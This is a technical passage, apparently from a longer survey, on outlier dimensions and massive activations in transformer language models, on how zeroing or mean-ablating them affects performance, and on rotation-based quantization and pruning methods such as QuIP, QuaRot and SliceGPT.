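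The two 2026 studies' results differ most on DynamicTanh. It performed as well as the usual norm in Shangwen Sun et al.'s experiments, but raised the loss from 1.96 to 2.22 in Qiu and colleagues'. Learning rates may explain much of the difference. Shangwen Sun et al. trained at 0.0003. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0043, where DynamicTanh diverged, and had to lower the rate to 0.0005 for it to converge. Normalisation may make the high rate possible, in which case models trained at a low rate would lose little without it. Adding gates to the attention and to DynamicTanh closed most of the gap in loss.

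On balance, massive activations are useful because they let a model switch an attention head off. The model uses them for this when softmax and pre-norm leave no easier way, and once trained, it depends on them. Their usefulness may not be the only reason they form, though. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that training pushes softmax towards putting its weight on few tokens anyway, which could produce sinks and massive activations even where a head gains nothing from them.

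### Would any direction do?

A massive activation can produce an attention sink along any fixed direction, even one spread over many coordinates. Suppose the first token's vector is mostly a large multiple of a unit vector u. RMSNorm turns it into approximately √d u, and multiplying by the key matrix then gives nearly the same key for every text. This only requires that u is the same for every text and that the multiple is large enough to outweigh the rest of the vector.

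A random rotation would spread the spikes of 2,000 and 1,000 over all 4,096 coordinates, at about 35 each. After the norm, a typical coordinate would be about 1, whereas without the rotation the two spiked coordinates are 57 and 29. The keys and attention weights would not change, so a LLaMA2-7B rotated with *QuaRot* has the same sinks as the original but no extreme coordinates. DynamicTanh is an exception among the designs above because it acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation would change its result.

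The benefit to attention can explain why the first token's vector becomes long and constant, but not why its length is concentrated in two or three coordinates. Adam and the norms' learned scales are the obvious candidates for causing this concentration. But in a model trained with OrthoAdam, a single scale in each norm and ordinary softmax, the first token's vector still had a kurtosis of 446. Little in that training run should have favoured the stream's axes, and the result remains unexplained.

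## What the outlier dimensions encode and what happens when they are removed

Unlike massive activations, outlier dimensions are large on most tokens. Researchers have studied them mostly by setting them to zero, which usually makes trained models perform much worse. This damage is hard to interpret because later layers rarely receive values near zero in these dimensions.

### Deleting two coordinates from BERT

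BERT normalises the stream itself after each addition, so setting a coordinate's learned scale and offset to zero in a layer's last norm also sets that coordinate of the stream to zero. In 2021 Kovaleva and colleagues did this in every layer for the outlier dimensions of six models. In BERT-base, the change affects 48 of 110 million parameters: a scale and an offset for two coordinates in 12 layers. As a control, they removed the same number of ordinary coordinates, repeating this with 1,000 random selections. The table gives the loss on masked words in Wikipedia text.

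| Model | Parameters set to zero | Intact | Without random coordinates | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

RoBERTa's loss of 7.85 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2,600, up from 7.

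Removing both outlier dimensions from BERT-base raises the loss by 2.23, which is more than the sum of the increases from removing only coordinate 308 (1.02) and only coordinate 381 (0.14). Either one coordinate can partly compensate for the loss of the other, or the errors compound.

The size of the deleted parameters explains only part of the damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues deleted the model's 24 largest scales and their offsets, the loss rose only to 2.74. Deleting the 24 largest offsets and their scales raised it to 3.42. Removing the two outliers from only the first or last layer also had little effect. The large losses appear when the same coordinate is removed from many layers.

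GPT-2 was more robust to the deletion of a single coordinate. In the version with 770 million parameters, deleting one raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but deleting six multiplied the perplexity by more than 300.

Removing the outliers also hurts performance on practical tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the tasks of GLUE, a collection of language tests, and then removed both outliers. Scores fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points, while removing a random pair lowered them by at most 1.1. The two coordinates matter for different tasks. Without 308, the model lost 23 points at rating how similar two sentences are and only 2 at judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Without 381, it lost 4 points on the similarity task and 22 on the grammar task.

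In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with five fine-tuning runs per task. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy fell from 84.5 to 58.4 percent. They also found two such coordinates in a vision transformer. Removing both lowered accuracy from 92.5 to 84.9 percent on a task with 100 image classes but hardly affected accuracy on a task with ten.

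When Kovaleva and colleagues removed the outliers before fine-tuning instead of after, BERT-base lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points, so fine-tuning can evidently adjust the remaining parameters to compensate.

### Zeroing outliers in models of up to 13 billion parameters

In 2022 Dettmers and colleagues ran two removal tests on larger models. In the first, they set the outlier dimensions to zero at the input to the attention matrices in only one layer at a time. On average, the largest attention weight fell from about 40 percent to about 20 percent. In the second, they removed the outliers and let the change pass through the network, which raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent. Removing seven random dimensions instead raised perplexity by about 0.1 percent and lowered the largest attention weight by at most 0.3 percent.

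Part of the effect on attention may come from attention sinks. In the smallest GPT-2, only one coordinate passed the threshold test. It was large on just 6 percent of the tokens, so it resembles a massive activation more than an outlier dimension. Removing it still lowered the largest attention weight from 45 to 19 percent.

### Position and token frequency

Luo and colleagues proposed that BERT's outliers encode a token's position. They trained a linear classifier to predict the position of a token from its vector, then measured each coordinate's contribution as the absolute value of the coordinate times its classifier weight. The outliers contributed most in every layer of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base.

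This measure favours large coordinates whether or not they are informative. A coordinate that equals 10 on every token and has a weight of 0.5 scores 5, although it can't distinguish any two positions. The classifier also had no bias term, so training may have put weight on a large constant coordinate to serve as one.

The positional embeddings provide more direct evidence. In BERT, only the embedding of the first position has an extreme value in the outlier coordinate, which could mark the start of the text. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 is the largest entry in 99.8 percent of the embeddings from the fourth position on. A value that is large at nearly every position does little to distinguish one position from another. Outliers also developed in Kaul and colleagues' later GPT-2 models without positional embeddings.

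There is better evidence that outlier dimensions encode token frequency. Puccetti and colleagues found that the sizes of BERT's two outlier coordinates, 308 and 381, correlate with how often a token occurs in the pre-training text far more strongly than the sizes of other coordinates do. For 381, the correlation peaks in the middle layers, where removing the coordinate also does the most harm. For 308, the correlation is strongest in the early layers, but removing the coordinate does the most harm near the output. A coordinate can therefore track frequency in one layer and matter for another reason in a later one.

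The outliers also help BERT's attention heads attend to separators and punctuation, which are among the most frequent tokens. In a text that Puccetti and colleagues examined, removing the outliers stopped the heads in layer 10 from concentrating on these tokens.

To test whether frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained BERT-medium three times from the same initial weights, each time on text prepared differently. The table shows MNLI accuracy in percent.

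| Training text | Intact | Without the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| A separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| A separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| A separator after every sentence, and rare tokens in place of many common ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

The third model depended far less on its outliers, which supports the frequency account. But replacing words at random also made it a worse model, as Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge, and a worse model may have less performance to lose when its outliers are removed. Separators were about ten times rarer in the second model's training text, yet that model depended on its outlier even more, so frequent separators can't be the main cause.

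### A constant push towards common words

Macocco and colleagues reported in 2025 that the outlier dimensions in the last layer have a more specific effect in recent models. They gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words and measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly. They then set either the outliers in the final vector or all the other dimensions to zero.

| Model | Outliers | Accuracy (%) | Without outliers | Outliers only |
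|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

Removing equally many random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

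The outlier dimensions favour a few very common tokens. OLMo2-13B predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 passages when only its outlier dimensions were left. Removing the outlier dimensions from Llama-3-8B increased the number of distinct tokens it predicted from 8,034 to 12,030.

Macocco and colleagues traced this to the scores that the head computes. A token's score is the dot product of the final vector with that token's row in the head, so it is exactly the sum of a part from the outliers and a part from the other coordinates. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outliers add about 5 to the score of "the" when the model predicts "the", roughly as much as the other 5,084 coordinates together. They add about the same amount to the score of "the" when the model predicts "States", but "States" scores higher because the other coordinates raise its score even more. The outliers thus add an almost constant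 amount, which the other coordinates have to outweigh whenever a rarer word fits better.

OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B have outliers too, but their contributions to each score nearly cancel, and removing them has almost no effect on performance. StableLM-2-12B loses 19 points when its outliers are removed, even though they don't systematically raise the score of any particular token. Large coordinates can therefore lack this function, or any obvious function.

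Pythia-12B comes to depend on its outlier dimensions late in training. At step 500, the model already overpredicted common words such as "the" and "and", but it had only one outlier in the last layer, and removing it did not change accuracy. By step 4,000 it had 38, and removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. At step 64,000, removal lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. The model therefore learned to favour common words before it relied on a few large coordinates to do so.

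The learned scales seem to contribute to the outliers. In Pythia-12B's final norm, 16 of the 52 most extreme scales belong to outlier dimensions, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. In Llama-3-8B, however, only the last feed-forward block appears to produce the outliers.

These results seem to contradict Puccetti and colleagues, who found that BERT predicts common tokens more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in architecture and in how outliers are defined. Where the outliers are removed probably matters too. Puccetti and colleagues deleted the coordinates in every layer, which disrupts the computation that identifies the right word, and the model then tends to predict common words instead. Llama-7B also predicted common words more often when its super weight was removed. Macocco and colleagues changed only the last vector, after that computation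 had finished.

### How one coordinate came to track uncertainty

A short training run of a GPT-2-sized model shows how a coordinate can take on this role. The model has 768 coordinates and 11 layers, and its output head has no bias term to store token frequencies. Within 600 steps, coordinate 275 became strongly negative for nearly all tokens. If the final vector consists of this coordinate alone, the model assigns each token a probability close to its overall frequency, which is the best prediction possible without context. Feed-forward neurons can push the coordinate further down when the context is ambiguous and back up when it is clear.

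The process began with an accident of the random initial weights:

1. The embedding of "the" happened to have the value −3.7 in coordinate 275, its most extreme entry. Because "the" makes up 3.4 percent of the training text, this moved the coordinate's average over the text to −0.22, one of the largest shifts among the 768 coordinates.
2. At the first step only the head could learn. Tokens that often follow "the" received negative weights for coordinate 275, and most of the others received positive ones. The tokens with negative weights were mainly common ones.
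3. At the second step the feed-forward blocks began to learn. Moving a vector towards negative values in coordinate 275 now raised the scores of common tokens, which are usually the right answer. The blocks pushed 98 percent of the vectors in that direction.
4. The coordinate was now negative after almost every token and not just after "the", so the head received a stronger signal to store token frequencies there, and the cycle repeated.

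Two more coordinates developed related roles. Coordinate 360 favours tokens that begin a document, and 573 favours tokens that continue a word. The direction that best reproduces the overall token frequencies has about half of its weight on 275 and a quarter on each of the other two.

This feedback explains why some direction grows, but it doesn't fully explain why that direction lies so close to an axis. A coordinate of −3.7 accounts for only about 2 percent of the squared length of a vector with 768 standard normal entries, so the embedding of "the" initially pointed mostly in other directions. By the symmetry argument, something that treats coordinates separately must have helped. Adam is the obvious candidate, but the run included no comparison of optimizers.

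### Task information after fine-tuning

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, asked how much a single coordinate can tell about a task. They fine-tuned eight models on five GLUE tasks with two possible answers each. They then took the coordinate of the sentence vector with the highest variance and predicted one answer above a threshold and the other below it. Averaged over the tasks, this simple rule came close to the full model in some cases:

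| Model | Full model (%) | One coordinate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 79.7 |
| ALBERT | 85.4 | 80.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1 | 74.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7 | 75.0 |
| RoBERTa | 88.2 | 71.2 |
| BERT | 83.6 | 69.4 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| DistilBERT | 80.5 | 63.9 |

Their outliers are coordinates whose variance is at least five times the average. This test selects coordinates that vary between sentences and excludes those that are large but constant. Fine-tuning on a task with two answers pushes the vectors for the two answers apart, and this difference would plausibly appear in the coordinates that vary most.

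More than one coordinate also carries the information. On a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, BERT's highest-variance coordinate gave an accuracy about 22 percent below the full model's, while its fifth-highest came within 0.6 percent. Still, higher variance correlated with better accuracy across coordinates.

Luo and colleagues' results support the view that this information is available elsewhere. They took sentence vectors from BERT and RoBERTa without fine-tuning, set the outliers to zero and trained a linear classifier to recognise the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed the outliers from every layer of a fine-tuned BERT, its score on one of the same tasks fell by 21 points. The layers need the outliers to compute good vectors, but a classifier trained on the finished vectors works about as well without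 them.

### What zeroing a coordinate measures

All of these experiments set the outliers to zero. When a coordinate has a large average, zeroing it deletes any information it carries about the current token, removes a constant that later layers adapted to during training, and shortens the vector, so that the next norm enlarges every other coordinate. Replacing the coordinate with its mean, known as mean ablation, deletes only the information about the current token.

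Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates. One is an outlier that averages 60 and equals 62 on the current token, and the others are standard normal. A ReLU hidden unit takes the vector as input after RMSNorm. Its weight on the outlier is −0.1, which acts as a threshold. Before division by the RMS, its other weights contribute a total of 8 on tokens where the unit should respond and 3 on tokens where it shouldn't.

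| Outlier set to | RMS | Outlier after the norm | Unit when it should respond | Unit when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 (unchanged) | 1.39 | 44.5 | 5.7 − 4.5 = 1.3 | 0 |
| 60 (its mean) | 1.37 | 43.8 | 5.8 − 4.4 = 1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

If the coordinate is replaced with its mean, the unit works almost as before. If it is set to zero, the unit responds to every token, and six times too strongly when it should respond. Zeroing would therefore make the coordinate look essential even though it carried almost no information about the token, while mean ablation would make it look irrelevant.

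In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the information lost when a component's output is replaced "deletion", and the effect of inserting a misleading value "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that harms the model least. They tested this on whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2, using a task about names. For the median component, the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as zero and 33 percent as much as the mean. Most of the damage from zeroing, and much of the damage from using the mean, therefore came from spoofing.

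Other work supports both parts of the example. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, and repeats its main experiments using means instead of zeros. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that zeroing changes the length of the residual stream more than other replacements do, by about 5 percent for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M.

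In convolutional image networks, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. This is likely because many units in such networks are normally at zero, so zero is a more typical value than the mean.

As described earlier, setting the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero ruined the model's performance, while setting them to their means did no harm. The closest comparison for outlier dimensions comes from Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025). In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, they removed the 1 percent of stream coordinates that responded most to a grammatical rule. The effects of replacing these coordinates with zero and with a mean correlated almost perfectly in models whose coordinates average close to zero, but only at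 0.54 in GPT-2. However, they used a single mean over all coordinates, which would still be far from an outlier's usual value.

The removal experiments therefore show that trained models need their outlier dimensions to stay near their usual values. In the 13-billion-parameter model that Dettmers and colleagues tested, the most common outlier had a median of −58 and quartiles of −63 and −45, so zero was far outside its normal range. The experiments don't measure how much information the outliers carry. Replacing each outlier with its mean would be the natural way to test that, and the correlation with token frequency suggests that this replacement would do some harm.

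Macocco and colleagues changed the last-layer vector after the final norm, so the rescaling doesn't occur there. The outliers in that layer add a nearly constant amount to each score, so replacing them with their means would preserve most of the push towards common words. This would presumably reduce accuracy much less than replacing them with zeros.

### Why a model can depend on outliers it never needed

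Removing the outlier coordinates from a trained model breaks it, yet models trained to have no outliers reach about the same loss. These findings are compatible because deleting a coordinate leaves all the other weights fixed, including those that adapted to a large value there, while changing the training method lets every weight develop differently from the start.

A randomly rotated copy of a model computes the same function as the original. If the original has one outlier dimension, the rotation spreads the outlier over all the coordinates, so zeroing any one of them removes little. Deleting the whole direction in which the old axis now points does exactly the same damage as zeroing the outlier did in the original. The model therefore depends on a direction in the stream, whether or not it coincides with an axis. The alignment only affects whether zeroing single coordinates will reveal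 that direction.

A model trained without outliers could therefore favor common tokens in one of two ways. It could use an equally strong direction that isn't aligned with any single axis, or it could do without such a direction, for example by storing each token's frequency in a bias term in the output head. One could tell which by searching the model for a direction that raises the scores of common tokens by a constant amount, and then deleting it.

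The experiments on BERT and Pythia fit this explanation. BERT's performance fell little when fine-tuning let it adapt to the deletion, and Pythia-12B already favoured common words before its outliers affected its accuracy. The need for a constant or a default guess seems to come from the task and the architecture. The dependence on particular coordinates builds up during training, as other weights adjust to the large values there.

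## Rotating a model before quantization

Rotating a transformer leaves its outputs unchanged if the arithmetic is exact. Quantization rounds each coordinate separately, so the rounding error depends on the coordinate system. Because outliers make rounding much less accurate, several quantization methods first rotate the model into a coordinate system without outliers.

### What one outlier does to a 4-bit grid

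The simplest rounding method spaces its grid evenly up to the largest absolute value. With N bits, the step between neighbouring grid points is

Δ = max |xᵢ| / (2^(N−1) − 1),

and the computer stores each number as the nearest whole multiple of Δ. With 4 bits the divisor is 7, so the grid has 15 points, from −7Δ to 7Δ.

The vector from the earlier worked example has one coordinate at 60 and 4,095 drawn from a standard normal distribution. The step is 60/7 ≈ 8.6, so every value between −4.3 and 4.3 rounds to zero. In a typical draw, rounding preserves the outlier but erases all 4,095 ordinary coordinates, which make up 53 percent of the vector's squared length. With 8 bits, the step would be 0.47, and most of the ordinary coordinates would round to coarse nonzero values.

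Multiplying the vector by a Hadamard matrix spreads the outlier across all the coordinates. The smallest useful Hadamard matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by √2, and repeated doubling gives larger ones. Every entry in the 4,096 × 4,096 version is 1/64 or −1/64, so the outlier of 60 adds or subtracts 60/64 ≈ 0.94 in each coordinate. The ordinary values still contribute roughly standard normal noise.

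| | Original | After the Hadamard rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest coordinate | 60 | about 4.6 |
| 4-bit step | 8.6 | about 0.66 |
| Squared length of the rounding error | about 4,095 | about 150 |

Rotating back does not change the length of the error, so the last row is a fair comparison.

### Keeping the original axes

A separate step size for each channel would also solve the problem. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested this in *SmoothQuant* by rounding the activations of OPT-66B to 8 bits. Average accuracy on four tasks was 69.5 percent before rounding and 69.4 percent with one step size per channel, but 33.1 percent with one step size for the whole table of activations. One step size per token did no better, at 32.9 percent, because nearly every token contains the outliers.

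Graphics processors can't use per-channel step sizes efficiently. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum over channels, which the hardware computes in integers. If all the terms share a step size, the hardware can multiply the finished sum by it once, but channel-specific step sizes would have to be applied to each term before the terms are added.

The LLM.int8() method of Dettmers and colleagues splits this sum in two. It multiplies channels with a value above 6 in 16 bits and the rest in 8 bits, then adds the results. Because so few channels contain outliers, the 16-bit part added only about 0.1 percent to memory use in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In the 2022 tests, the 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.45 at full precision, 16.48 with all channels in 8 bits, and 12.45 with the split.

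The split saves memory but doesn't always save time. Dettmers and colleagues found that it ran about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic for matrices the size of those in a 175-billion-parameter model. But on OPT-13B, Xiao and colleagues found that it took 237 milliseconds to process a batch of four 256-token texts, compared with 153 milliseconds for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic.

SmoothQuant instead shrinks the outlier channels and enlarges the weights that read them. It divides channel j of a matrix's input by a number sⱼ and multiplies the matching weights by sⱼ, which leaves the product unchanged:

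sⱼ = (largest activation in channel j)^α / (largest weight for channel j)^(1−α)

Suppose an outlier channel peaks at 60, an ordinary one peaks at 3.75, and the largest weight for each is 0.6. With α = 0.5, the divisors are 10 and 2.5. The activations now peak at 6 and 1.5, and so do the weights. The ratio between the activation peaks has fallen from 16 to 4, but the ratio between the largest weights has risen from 1 to 4.

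As shown earlier, scaling dimensions by different factors doesn't commute with RMSNorm. SmoothQuant avoids this problem by dividing each dimension by its own factor after the normalization, so these factors can be absorbed into the norm's learned scales. The outliers remain in the residual stream.

SmoothQuant works very well at 8 bits. OPT-175B averaged 66.9 percent on seven tasks before rounding, 35.5 percent after plain 8-bit rounding and 66.8 percent with SmoothQuant. At 4 bits, neither the activations nor the weights have enough precision to absorb the outliers, and LLaMA2-7B's perplexity rises from 5.47 to 83. According to *DFRot* (2024), the weakness of rescaling is that it moves the outliers into the weights without eliminating them.

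### Incoherence: a limit on the largest coordinate

A rotation can shrink the largest coordinate without creating a large one elsewhere. Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) made this precise in *QuIP*, a method for rounding weights. They call an m × n weight matrix W μ-incoherent if

|Wᵢⱼ| ≤ μ ‖W‖ / √(mn) for every entry,

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In other words, no entry exceeds μ times the root mean square. A small μ means that there are no outliers. For a vector, the same definition compares the largest coordinate with the RMS. The example vector has μ ≈ 44 before the Hadamard rotation and about 3.4 after it.

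Chee and colleagues proved that random rotations make any matrix incoherent with high probability, with a μ that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the matrix's size. Tseng, Chee and colleagues (2024) improved the bound in *QuIP#* by using a Hadamard matrix with random signs. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a vector x with n coordinates:

1. Flip the sign of each coordinate at random, then apply the Hadamard matrix. Each new coordinate is a sum of the terms ±xⱼ/√n with independent random signs.
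2. The squares of these terms add up to (x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n, which is RMS(x)². By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the probability that a new coordinate exceeds t × RMS(x) in size is at most 2e^(−t²/2).
3. The probability that any of the n coordinates does so is at most n times as large. If we allow a total failure probability of δ, every coordinate stays below √(2 ln(2n/δ)) × RMS(x).

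For n = 4,096 and δ = 1 percent, the limit is 5.2 times the RMS. This holds for any vector chosen independently of the signs, however extreme its outliers. For weight matrices rotated on both sides, Tseng and colleagues proved a bound of μ = 2 ln(4mn/δ), which is about 45 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. An unrotated matrix of that size with a single nonzero entry has μ = 4,096.

The random signs matter because a plain Hadamard matrix can create an outlier. The 4 × 4 version turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 0), since the vector is parallel to one of the rows. With thousands of coordinates, random signs make such a match extremely unlikely.

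Incoherence also helps with error compensation during rounding. QuIP rounds a weight matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the errors so far. This works only if the inputs to different columns are correlated, meaning that H, the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x, is not diagonal. Chee and colleagues proved that without incoherence, a bound based only on the eigenvalues of H can't guarantee any advantage over plain rounding. If H has only k nonzero eigenvalues and its eigenvectors are μ-incoherent, the worst-case error is at most μ²k/n times that of random rounding up or down. Rotation helps because it moves the eigenvectors away from the axes.

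In 2023 tests on OPT-30B at 2 bits per weight, plain rounding gave a perplexity of 41,548. Adding QuIP's rotations and rescaling reduced it to 12.0, close to the unrounded model's 9.6. With the compensating method, the same processing reduced perplexity from 71.7 to 11.5.

QuIP has to apply its rotations whenever the model runs, which raised the time per token from 53 to 81 milliseconds in OPT-66B. QuIP# uses a Hadamard transform, which takes less computation, about n log n additions and subtractions instead of n√n multiplications. It also gave better results for LLaMA2-70B at 2 bits, where perplexity fell from 5.90 with QuIP to 4.58 with QuIP#'s rotation and a simple grid. The rest of QuIP#'s improvements lowered it to 3.91, compared with 3.12 for the original model.

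One of those improvements is a grid for groups of eight weights, designed for Gaussian-distributed values. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) cautions that this distribution is a design assumption, not a proven property of the rotated weights. Rotation seems to matter more than the grid, at least at moderate precision. In a 5-bit test, *PolarQuant* (2026) attributes 98 percent of the improvement to rotation and 2 percent to the better grid.

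### QuaRot, step by step

QuIP and QuIP# round only the weights. *QuaRot* also rounds the activations and the cache, where the model stores keys and values of earlier tokens. Most of its rotations cost nothing at run time, because they follow the symmetry of the residual stream:

1. **Fold the norms.** Absorb each norm's learned scales into the next matrix, as described earlier.
2. **Rotate the stream.** Choose one Hadamard matrix R with random signs and build it into the stored weights, as in the earlier derivation. This happens once, before the model runs.
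3. **Rotate the feed-forward hidden layer.** The hidden vector h has outliers of its own, but the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, so no earlier matrix can absorb a rotation. The program therefore computes a Hadamard transform Hh each time the model runs. The stored output matrix becomes RDHᵀ, which undoes H.
4. **Rotate the values.** Between a head's value matrix and its output matrix, attention only averages over tokens. A rotation within each head can therefore go into the two matrices in advance. A further transform, which mixes the heads, has to run online.
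5. **Rotate the queries and keys.** Llama models turn pairs of coordinates in these vectors by angles that depend on the token's position. This step blocks an advance rotation, so the program applies the same Hadamard transform to queries and keys afterwards. Their dot products stay the same.

*QuaRot* counts steps 3 and 4 as adding one and a half online transforms per layer. The program then rounds each token's activations on a grid like the one in the example, but cuts off the top 10 percent of the range. It rounds the weights with GPTQ, which Chee and colleagues proved equivalent to QuIP's rounding method without the rotations.

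The table gives the 2024 results for Llama 2 with 4-bit weights and activations, measured as perplexity on Wikipedia text. OmniQuant learns its rescaling factors, and QUIK keeps 256 outlier channels at higher precision.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 5.47 | 4.88 | 3.32 |
| SmoothQuant | 83.12 | 35.88 | – |
| OmniQuant | 14.26 | 12.30 | – |
| QUIK | 8.87 | 7.78 | 6.91 |
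| QuaRot | 6.10 | 5.40 | 3.79 |

Average accuracy on six tasks fell from 69.8 to 65.6 percent in the 7B model and from 77.1 to 76.0 percent in the 70B model. At 8 bits, the 7B model had a perplexity of 5.50 even with plain rounding of the weights.

Llama 3 degraded much more at 4 bits. Perplexity rose from 6.14 to 8.16 in the 8B model and from 2.86 to 6.66 in the 70B model, whose accuracy dropped by almost 11 points. Removing the outliers therefore doesn't make every model easy to round. Later methods, covered in the next section, learn the rotation instead of drawing it at random.

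Rotation has also helped in vision models, but it had to be adapted, because applying the original recipe unchanged tended to do severe damage. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) tested an adapted version on CLIP, which scores 68.3 percent without rounding. At 6 bits, accuracy was 0.2 percent with plain rounding and 55.9 percent with the adapted rotations.

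The 4-bit arithmetic saves more time than the online transforms add. On a consumer graphics card, a layer of the 70B model processed prompts up to 3.3 times as fast as in 16 bits and used about 3.9 times less memory when generating text. Rotating the 70B model took five minutes.

*QuaRot* reports that the online transforms add at most 7 percent overhead, which roughly matches its timings for feed-forward layers. Its timings show 16 to 19 percent overhead for a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, the size of the attention output matrix in the 13B model, though the layer is still about 2.6 times as fast as in 16 bits. For the cache, *SAW-INT4* (2026) reduces the overhead further by dividing each head's coordinates into small groups and rotating each group separately.

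### What rotation does to a massive activation

*QuaRot* did worse with a random orthogonal matrix in place of the Hadamard matrix in step 2. Perplexity was 7.45 instead of 6.10 for the 7B model, and 4.07 instead of 3.79 for the 70B model. Massive activations may explain the difference. Suppose one coordinate is 2,000 and the other 4,095 are about 0.2. A Hadamard matrix makes every coordinate about 31 or −31. A random rotation produces coordinates that resemble Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 31, and the largest is about 120, so the 4-bit step is about 17 instead of 4.5.

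Even a quantization step of 4.5 is far too coarse for values of 0.2, so the ordinary coordinates of this token are still lost. The bound on incoherence does not prevent this, because it limits the largest coordinate relative to the length of the whole vector, and nearly all of that length comes from the spike. This loss may do little harm in the residual stream, because the model uses such a token mostly as a constant.

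The feed-forward hidden layer has the same problem. *SignRot* (2026) examined the input to the output matrix in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B, where a few hidden units create the model's massive activations. After a randomised Hadamard transform, the values fell into separate clusters, like the groups near 31 and −31 in the example, and much of the grid covered the empty space between them. The paper proposes choosing the transform's signs so that the outlier adds the same amount to every coordinate, which leaves all the values in a single bell-shaped cluster. In the example, a grid fitted to the cluster around 31 could have steps of about 0.1.

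### SliceGPT: rotating in order to delete

SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al., 2024) uses the same symmetry to concentrate the stream's content in as few coordinates as possible, then deletes the other coordinates. QuaRot instead spreads the content evenly over all coordinates.

Suppose a stream has two coordinates and its tokens are (3, 3), (−2, −2) and (1, 1). Both coordinates are equally large, so deleting either one loses half of the squared length. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the tokens lie on a single axis, and deleting the other coordinate loses nothing. For a real model, SliceGPT collects stream vectors x from sample texts, adds up the matrices xxᵀ, and uses the eigenvectors of the sum as the new axes. These are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the total squared length along its component. SliceGPT keeps the components with the largest eigenvalues and deletes the rows and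 columns of the weight matrices that correspond to the rest.

Ashkboos and colleagues first tried deleting the smallest columns without rotating the model, and perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions. The original coordinates are therefore a poor guide to what can be removed, even though a few of them stand out clearly.

The principal components differ from one block to the next because each block adds new content to the stream. A single rotation would fit most blocks badly, so SliceGPT gives each block its own. As described earlier, blocks normally have to share one rotation because their outputs are added together. SliceGPT avoids this requirement by converting the stream from each block's coordinates to the next block's. If one block uses the coordinates R₁x and the next uses R₂x, the stream is multiplied by R₂R₁ᵀ between them. The stream otherwise passes between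 blocks only through additions, so no existing weight matrix can absorb this conversion. It therefore requires extra memory and computation, though deletion shrinks these matrices too.

The table shows the effect of deleting 25 percent of the coordinates, without any retraining. Accuracy is the average over five tasks.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
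|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.85 | 11.90 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| OPT-66B | 9.33 | 9.68 | 66.2 | 65.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | 7.24 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 3.32 | 4.60 | 76.6 | 73.6 |

A short fine-tuning run brought LLaMA2-70B back to 75.6 percent. The smaller model fit on five GPUs instead of seven and took 215 milliseconds per token instead of 252. Because the conversion matrices add parameters, deleting 30 percent of the coordinates cut the parameter count by less than 30 percent, from 70 billion to about 51.6 billion.

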